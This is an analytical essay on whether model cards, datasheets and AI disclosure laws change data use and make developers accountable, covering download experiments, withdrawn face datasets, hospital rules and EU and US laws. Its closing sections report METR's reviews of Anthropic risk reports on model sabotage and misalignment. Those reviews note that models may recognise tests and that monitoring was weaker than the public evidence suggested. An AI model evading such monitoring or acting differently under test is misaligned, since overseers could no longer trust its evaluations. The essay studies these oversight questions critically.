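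The workshops recommended that reviewers see a model earlier, while its developers are still working on it and thinking about ethical questions. Some clients already submitted exploratory models, but others sent in finished ones, when criticism is hard to act on. The staff also worried that clients might omit unfavourable facts from the model card, and saw pressing for those facts as part of the moderator's job.

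When the team later asked what the pilot had achieved, one participant answered "Not yet" and called it a good starting point for reflection. Another wanted more tangible changes to the review itself. The centre does not require clients to make the changes that its volunteer reviewers recommend, and the reviewers said they could not see what difference their work had made to the models.

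## Whether documentation changes which data and models are used

A document that comes too late to change a model can still discourage people from using it. The fourth premise in the case for documentation is that people who read about the limits of a dataset or model choose a different one or deploy it somewhere else.

Models with cards drew about nine in ten downloads on Hugging Face in 2022. Cards may attract users, but developers may also put more work into documenting a model once it becomes popular, or well-staffed laboratories may produce both good models and good cards. Download figures can't separate these explanations, so somebody had to add cards to existing models and see what happened.

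### Adding cards to 42 popular models

Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards affect downloads in November 2022. They searched Hugging Face's 5,000 most downloaded models for recent ones with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 of them, averaging just under 600 words. The first 26 cards went up in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later. The team then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

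That comparison alone could mislead, because downloads across the site rise and fall together. The team therefore also tracked 92 control models, drawn at random from those that met the same conditions but got no new card. The estimated effect is the change in downloads for the models with new cards minus the change for the controls, which is called a difference in differences. If downloads rose by 10% for the first group and 4% for the controls, the estimate would be six percentage points.

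The regression formula does the same subtraction:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the new cards, so that one very popular model cannot dominate the result. Treated is 1 for a model that got a new card and 0 for a control. After is 1 for the later three weeks and 0 for the earlier three. Between periods, Y changes by β₂ for the controls and by β₂ + β₃ for the models with new cards, so β₃ is the estimated effect of a card.

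| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, β₂ is 0.024 and β₂ + β₃ is 0.022, so the estimated effect is −0.002, which is practically zero. In the second batch, the models with new cards gained significantly more than the controls (p = 0.01).

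Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the first batch's controls gained downloads over the same period.

They also point out that the samples were small, which seems a better explanation for the mismatch. If 12 of the 16 models in the second batch had not changed, the other four would only have needed to slightly more than double to produce the 29% rise. A popular tutorial that used one of those models could have that effect even if its card made no difference. Across all 42 models the average rise was about 12%, nearly all of it from the smaller batch. The experiment is weak evidence that cards sometimes attract users, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

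Even a solid rise in downloads would not show that people were choosing models better, because a frank model card should deter some users. Suppose people download a model 1,000 times a week, and 300 of those downloads are for tasks it does badly. A good card deters 200 of the 300 and attracts 100 new users with suitable tasks. Downloads fall by 10%, to 900, even though the share for suitable tasks rises from 70% to 89%. A card with clear instructions but no mention of limits might well increase downloads by attracting both suitable and unsuitable users.

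A new card also explains what the model does and how to run it, and it may make the model easier to find in a search. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of any information in the cards about limits.

### Face datasets after their makers withdrew them

Withdrawing a dataset is the strictest limit its maker can place on it, so what happens afterwards is a useful test of whether such limits affect use. In April 2019 two well-known datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, went offline after an outside investigation criticised how their makers had collected the images and what other people were doing with them. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs of public figures. DukeMTMC was video of people at Duke University, meant for programs that follow a person from one camera to the next.

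Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), traced the later use of both datasets and of Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available. They sampled papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives (new datasets and models that others had made from it), and examined 946 papers in all.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
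| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Papers in the sample that used it or a derivative | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | Not withdrawn |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets cover about a fifth of the citing papers, so the full totals for 2020 were probably around 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC. These figures are underestimates, because the team kept finding derivatives that were missing from its list. Some researchers may have run their experiments before the withdrawal and published later, but that is unlikely to explain most of the papers.

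People kept using MS-Celeb-1M partly because copies were easy to get. Two public archives still offered the dataset, five other datasets contained its images, and 20 GitHub projects offered models trained on it.

The other reason is that neither withdrawal came with a clear explanation. Microsoft left filler text on the dataset's website and told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". The DukeMTMC page stopped working. One of its creators apologised in June 2019 for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel. A student who downloaded a derivative in 2020 might never have learned that anyone objected to it. The 2020 figures are therefore weaker evidence against the fourth premise than they first appear, since many of these researchers may have had no stated limit on their use of the data.

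Microsoft also made matters worse by taking down the page, because the page held the official copy of the licence, which forbade people to pass on the data or anything derived from it.

The MS-Celeb-1M licence is a better test of whether people respect a written limit. It explicitly allowed only non-commercial research and had been public for years. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on the dataset. Three kept the restriction, and the other 18 allowed commercial use of their models. A company that read the terms of one of those 18 models could easily not know that the dataset was limited to non-commercial research.

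Some developers knew about such restrictions but had decided that they didn't matter. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 14 online discussions about whether a company may use a model trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes that data licences don't cover trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, reported legal advice that such a model might be different enough from the data to be used commercially, but could not give an official answer. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that limits on use need to be in the model's terms as well as the data's.

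Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects that still used it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier count. However, the two counts used different methods. The later one relied on Google after a search of GitHub found no systems, so it could easily have missed some.

### Twelve years of Labeled Faces in the Wild

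Labeled Faces in the Wild was released in 2007 without a warning about commercial use. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues first advised against high-stakes uses. A disclaimer added in 2019 said that nobody should use the dataset "to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose".

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found four commercial systems whose sellers were advertising their scores on the dataset despite the disclaimer. That is few, but we don't know how many sellers advertised such scores before, so we can't tell whether the disclaimer persuaded others to stop. It had no legal force, and sellers with good scores have a reason to keep advertising them.

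The disclaimer was also on the dataset's website, where buyers were unlikely to see it. Someone choosing a face-recognition system reads the seller's page, which gives the score, and has no particular reason to look up the dataset behind it. The people most likely to see the disclaimer were researchers downloading the photographs, most of whom were not selling face-recognition systems.

This is difficult partly because technology changes what a dataset is good for. In 2007, few face-recognition programs were accurate enough to sell, so a warning about commercial products would have seemed unnecessary. By 2019, thousands of papers had cited the dataset, and companies could quote years of scores on it.

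### BookCorpus, a datasheet seven years late

In 2014 researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced BookCorpus, a collection of free ebooks from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. They described it with a short paragraph and six summary statistics. By April 2021 developers had used it to train more than 30 influential language models, including Google's BERT and early versions of OpenAI's GPT.

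Only then did anyone answer the datasheet questions about it. Bandy and Vincent, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (2021), analysed the files and found several problems that the original description hadn't mentioned:

- The dataset supposedly held 11,038 books, but only 7,185 of them were different. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times.
- The makers had meant to include only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that and 98 were empty, probably because the text had been cut off or lost.
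- Many books carried notices that forbade copying. One sentence, which rules out redistribution for any purpose, occurred 111 times, and there were hundreds of similar ones.
- Nobody had asked the authors. At least 323 of the books later went on sale, so BookCorpus was giving away what their authors now charged for.
- Romance novels were heavily over-represented compared with a later version of the collection, and some were explicitly for adults. A model trained on them might reproduce sexual content or stereotypes in quite different settings.

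An earlier datasheet disclosing the duplicates in BookCorpus would quite possibly have changed who used it. Repeated text is a known problem in training language models, and repeated passages were removed from C4, another large collection. A developer who knew that a third of the BookCorpus files were repeats could have quickly deleted them. The original project matched sentences in books with dialogue in films. The repeats did not necessarily spoil that work, so the researchers may have had little reason to look for them.

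It is more doubtful that documentation would have prevented the copyright problem. The Guardian reported in 2016 that researchers had used the books without asking, and Google released BERT two years later. BERT's developers may never have seen the article, but more documentation probably would not have stopped a company from using a convenient free collection that other researchers were already using.

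Bandy and Vincent could not test either possibility because they wrote their datasheet after the models it concerned were built. They advise caution in using BookCorpus or its derivatives, such as a newer collection from the same website, for any task. This advice can influence only future choices and can't remove duplicated or copyrighted books from a model that millions of people already use.

The BookCorpus case is better evidence of how much users can miss without a datasheet. When Bandy and Vincent wanted to inspect the dataset, its makers no longer offered it for download, and the two researchers could get the files only through a security flaw in the website. In 2021, someone choosing a language model trained on BookCorpus had no easy, lawful way to find out that the dataset contained thousands of duplicates.

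### Predictive tools in American hospitals

Health care offers a more direct test because hospitals must decide which tools to buy and where to use them. Many US hospitals have electronic record systems with software that predicts, for example, which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before relying on the alerts, a children's hospital needs to know whether the developer tested the tool only on adults.

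Since January 2025, federal rules from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) have required the health record systems it certifies to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. This is roughly a model card, and ONC calls it that. The requirement covers tools supplied as part of the certified system, as Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) explains, so a hospital that bought a tool separately could not count on getting the same information.

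The requirement is about to end. In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop it, along with 34 of the 60 criteria for certification. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that it still drops the model card requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers must keep providing the information and applying risk management to these tools until 28 December.

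ONC gave three main reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams rather than for clinicians.

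The commenters have a point, because by the time an alert appears on a nurse's screen, the hospital has already bought the tool and the nurse can't replace it. The certification criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires the software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate these tools, so most clinicians would never have made the choice that the card was supposed to inform. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. People read nutrition labels when they shop, so the number who read them at meals would be a poor measure of the labels' value.

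Still, the commenters' argument is about who could have used the cards and doesn't show that they did. The useful figures for the fourth premise would be how many hospitals turned down a tool because of its card, limited it to certain wards, or asked the developer for more tests. Nonalgorithmic reports no such figures for either ONC's point about clinicians or the commenters' point about committees. The rule will also have been in force for less than two years, and hospitals don't replace their record systems often, so many had probably not made a major purchase in that time.

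*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports warnings that the change would abolish the only federal transparency requirement for AI in certified record systems, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers.

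The removal will allow a rough comparison between hospitals that demand the information and those that don't. But hospitals that demand it are likely to be more careful in other ways too, such as testing a tool on their own patients first. If their tools worked better, it would be hard to tell how much the cards contributed.

### What a decisive trial would measure

A better trial could adapt Liang and colleagues' design to measure a different outcome. Researchers would randomly assign several hundred poorly documented models to keep their existing cards, get a detailed card that omits the model's limits, or get the same detailed card with the limits included. Comparing the results for the two detailed cards would separate the effect of stating the limits from the effect of better instructions.

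The researchers would then ask a random sample of the people who had downloaded each model what they were using it for. Judges who didn't know which card a person had seen would decide whether that use fell within the model's limits. The main result would be the share of uses outside those limits. If that share were 30% when the card omitted the limits and 20% when it stated them, the trial would need about 290 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because people who use the same model tend to use it for similar things.

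The trial should also track what people use instead when a card puts them off a model. An online platform that learns from the card how many images of Black children OpenAI's abuse-image classifier misses might switch to a competitor that has published nothing. If the trial tracked only OpenAI's classifier, the switch would count as a success for the card, even if the competitor's product missed more of these images.

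Researchers could offer many hospital purchasing committees the same shortlist of sepsis tools and give the source attributes to a randomly chosen half of them. A year later, they would compare missed cases and false alarms among each hospital's patients, broken down by group. They would also check how often staff had switched a tool on for patients it was not meant for.

This requires hospitals to record what a tool recommended and what staff then did, which is feasible. In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance, records from Texas show that the AI approved 62% of requests and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Similar records for a sepsis tool would show whether it performed as well as the hospital expected from its card.

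Such a trial would be slow, and developers would have to cooperate. An easier study could ask real committees to choose between invented tools. One tool would have the best overall accuracy but a clearly stated weakness on the kind of patients the hospital mostly treats. The researchers would count how many committees still chose it.

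## When documentation makes developers answerable, and what the law requires

People who don't build or choose models also read model cards and datasheets. The fifth premise in the case for documentation is that regulators, journalists and the people a system affects can use these documents to hold developers to account.

In a common definition, from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

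Publishing a document explains a system but doesn't by itself make the developer answerable for it. Suppose a vendor reports in its model card that its gender classifier misclassifies 30% of darker-skinned women, and an airport uses the product to stop passengers anyway. A woman who misses her flight as a result can read the card, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to answer her questions or anyone to rule on her complaint. If she can sue, the card becomes much more useful, because it shows that the vendor knew about the errors and that the airport could have known.

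An account also doesn't have to be public. A financial regulator, for example, can question a bank in private and then fine it. Publishing documentation, even 200 pages of it, doesn't by itself make a company answerable to anyone.

### Whether documents protect the public or the developer

Critics argue that documentation mostly protects the developer. In many countries a maker may be liable if it fails to warn customers of a known danger, so a written warning is a useful defence. A vendor that writes "not for high-stakes decisions" on a model card can blame any harm on the customer who ignored the warning, without changing the product. Critics also complain that a thoughtful document improves a company's reputation while the company goes on selling the same product, a practice often called ethics washing. Both complaints can be right even if everything in the document is true.

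Defenders reply that a written claim gives outsiders something to check. If a vendor had claimed in 2017 that its software misclassified only 1% of darker-skinned women, *Gender Shades* would have disproved the claim, and a customer who had relied on it might have had grounds to sue. Nobody could refute Microsoft's statement that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", because it was true of every product on the market.

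Which side is right about a document depends largely on how specific it is. A developer that thinks mainly about lawsuits will prefer general disclaimers to precise error rates, because a disclaimer commits it to nothing and an error rate can turn out to be wrong. Such disclaimers were very common in the limitations sections of popular models on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's policies illustrate the same incentive. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes how it manages the most serious risks from its models. California now requires large developers to publish a document of this kind and can penalise them for breaking it. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet this requirement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that the framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions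 on models the company uses internally. Calvin also complains that the latest RSP drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility matters when the technology changes every few months. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces, and to put its more ambitious promises in one that it can rewrite. The public can read both documents, but only the state's attorney general can sue, and only over the one that the law enforces.

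A news story gives the defenders better support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on the company's own risk report, published in August 2026. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering such a lapse, so the report exposed Anthropic to embarrassment instead of protecting it. Similarly, the racial gap reported in OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier led outside specialists to press for improvements. In both cases, though, the consequence was bad publicity, which a company can ignore.

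### What the main laws require

Unlike voluntary documentation, a law can create a forum with the power to demand answers from developers and to punish them. The table summarises the main documentation duties in the European Union, California and New York, with the dates that apply now.

| Law and document | Who writes it | Who may read it | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation for high-risk systems | The system's provider, usually its developer | Authorities; buyers get separate instructions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products |
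| EU AI Act: documentation for general-purpose models | The model's provider | EU and national authorities on request; firms building on the model get a shorter version | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: training-data summary | The model's provider | Anyone | The same | The same |
| California AB 2013: training-data summary | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Anyone | None in the act itself | 1 January 2026 |
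| California SB 53: safety framework and transparency report | Developers of the largest models; the framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Anyone, with redactions | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: safety framework and transparency report | Much the same developers | Anyone, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

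### High-risk systems in the European Union

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, or if it is a safety component of a product like a lift. Before selling such a system, the provider must write technical documentation on how it was designed, trained and tested.

Most of what the act requires is similar to what datasheets and model cards cover. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data, which must cover where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The provider must also document the system's accuracy for the particular groups it is meant for, and foreseeable sources of discrimination.

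The public has no right to read this documentation. The provider keeps the file for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. Buyers receive instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. A program that classifies faces by gender would probably count as high-risk, because the act's list includes using biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics. The airport could then expect the vendor to provide error rates. Passengers would have no right to see them, but anyone who suspects a breach of the act may complain to the authority, which can demand the file.

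This arrangement encourages candour, because a provider can disclose a weakness to an official without losing customers or revealing its methods to competitors. But it works only if officials ask for the file and understand it. Three raters who applied the same rubric to the ethics section of a NeurIPS dataset gave it three different marks, so national authorities may well disagree about what counts as adequate documentation.

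The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the 2027 date covers the act's list of sensitive uses.

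The delay could permanently exempt some systems, because the act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. A vendor that starts selling a recruitment program in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to write the file for it, unless a public authority uses the program.

The amendments also removed an obstacle to measuring errors by group. Developers often do not know people's race or health, and European data-protection law restricts the use of such information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A bank should therefore find it easier to check lawfully whether its credit model works badly for some ethnic groups, though it would still have to obtain data on ethnicity.

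### General-purpose models in the European Union

The documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to document models they released before August 2025. The provider must describe the model's design, training and testing, including the computing power and energy it used, and keep the description up to date. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see the description.

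Firms that build products on the model are entitled to a shorter version, which leaves out some of the information they need most. Both versions cover the type and source of the training data and how the provider cleaned them, but only the version for officials covers how the provider selected the data and what it did to detect bias. A company that adapts a language model to screen job applicants would be responsible for unfair results but could not use this rule to find out how the provider had checked for bias.

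The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, combines the two versions. It labels each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or the firms that build on the model, so a provider can keep one record and extract what each reader is entitled to. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both versions unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

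No provider is exempt from publishing a summary of its training data, for which the Commission supplies a template. The provider must list the main datasets, describe what it collected from the web, and say whether it used data from its own users or text generated by other models. It must also name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content used. This particularly helps publishers, because a newspaper can check whether its domain is listed.

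The template is much vaguer about quantity. It has three bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, so two models in that band could have been trained on very different amounts of text.

OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra covers the training data in more detail than the model's system card, so in this case the law added to what the company already published. The summary is still of little use to someone worried about unfair treatment. Knowing that a model was trained on web pages, licensed archives and users' conversations doesn't reveal whether it will misunderstand speakers of a particular dialect. Under the act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and its stated purpose is to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights.

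### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 has a similar aim. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a federal court's description of the law, which requires developers of generative AI publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) mentions the sources of the data, when the developer collected the data, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information.

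Six of the twelve topics begin with the word "whether", so a developer could apparently comply on copyright, licensing and personal information with a one-word answer to each. Gebru and colleagues tried to discourage such answers in datasheets. None of the twelve topics covers which groups of people are missing from the data or what the data are unsuitable for. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. A photographer could learn from the required documentation that an image generator was trained on copyrighted pictures, but not whether their own were among them.

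Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". On this view, the state takes xAI's property by forcing it to describe them, which the Fifth Amendment forbids without compensation. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also lists a Fourteenth Amendment claim.

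In early March 2026 the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge wrote that xAI had not shown it was likely to win because it had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI would have had a stronger case if it had identified a dataset whose mention in a high-level summary would help a competitor. In May the company asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

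Groups that support the law have joined the appeal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief filed on 22 July, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works obtained from other people. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that no company could do so without giving away its secrets. CAIDP, which backs the law, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

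A disclosure law is easier to defend in court if it requires only a vague summary, which reveals few trade secrets but tells readers little. If California asked for the share of each source or each group of people, the answers would be much more useful, though xAI's trade-secret argument would also be stronger.

### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under SB 53, these developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played.

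The transparency report resembles the opening of a model card. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists the release date, supported languages and types of output among the report's contents under the New York law. Both laws require developers to state intended uses, but neither requires error rates by group. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hiring model that wrongly rejected thousands of older applicants would fall outside that definition. These laws therefore reinforce the shift in system cards from fairness towards dangerous capabilities.

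SB 53 gives written claims some legal force. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a redacted passage could still turn up in a later investigation.

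New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. The office might eventually require more than the act does.

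The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. State penalties could add up over several violations, but a large developer is more likely to worry about its reputation than about the fine.

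No authority seems to have fined a developer under these documentation rules yet. This is weak evidence about whether the rules work, because the duties for high-risk systems and New York's law have not taken effect, and the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. The state laws may also change. According to Mowshowitz, a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress would have overridden much state law.

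### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most of these laws let the developer decide what to write and give the public no way to check it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has compared several of Anthropic's risk reports with information the company did not publish. METR had no legal right to see that information and depended on Anthropic's consent.

| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw | Conclusion |
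|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in Anthropic's February report | The report and further non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its claim that risk was very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report only | Risk low, but the report inadequate as proof |
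| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | A private version and extensive other data | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

METR (2026) said in March that it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its agreement with Anthropic rested partly on evidence from outside the report. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion of the February report as originally received alongside an updated one, and advised people to read the original, which lets them see what was wrong before the company had a chance to fix it.

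The October review reveals the most about what a public document can conceal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. In a section on limitations, Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report is unusually thorough compared with most model cards.

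Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the reviewers are right, a more capable model could by itself make the low-risk conclusion false.

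The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, which might, for instance, have shown others how to evade the monitoring.

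The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight, and they could not examine the data behind the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor and did not affect the conclusions.

Anthropic had given one of its own models wider access than these reviewers had. The Next Web reports that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 searched the company's internal messages, documents and code for 24 minutes to check whether the draft risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model disclosed at the start of its review that it was a Claude model assessing Anthropic's work. This is a quick way to catch mistakes, but it isn't an audit, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the report is partly about whether such models can be trusted.

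METR got much more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company wrote in public and in private. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

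The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it would be hard to call false, but it misled readers about how close the figure was to two and how uncertain the company was. A law against misleading statements might not cover it, particularly if the law excuses statements made in good faith, and an outsider could hardly have objected without seeing the private version. The difference also mattered to the overall judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the August report lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report.

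METR's greater access also came with limits on what it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The public has to trust METR's interpretation, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to prefer a reassuring one.

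METR has two of the powers in Bovens's definition, asking questions and passing judgement, but it cannot impose consequences. California's attorney general can seek a penalty but has no evaluators inside the company. The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining these powers, since it can demand a general-purpose model's documentation, test the model and fine the provider. It has had all three powers only since 2 August 2026.
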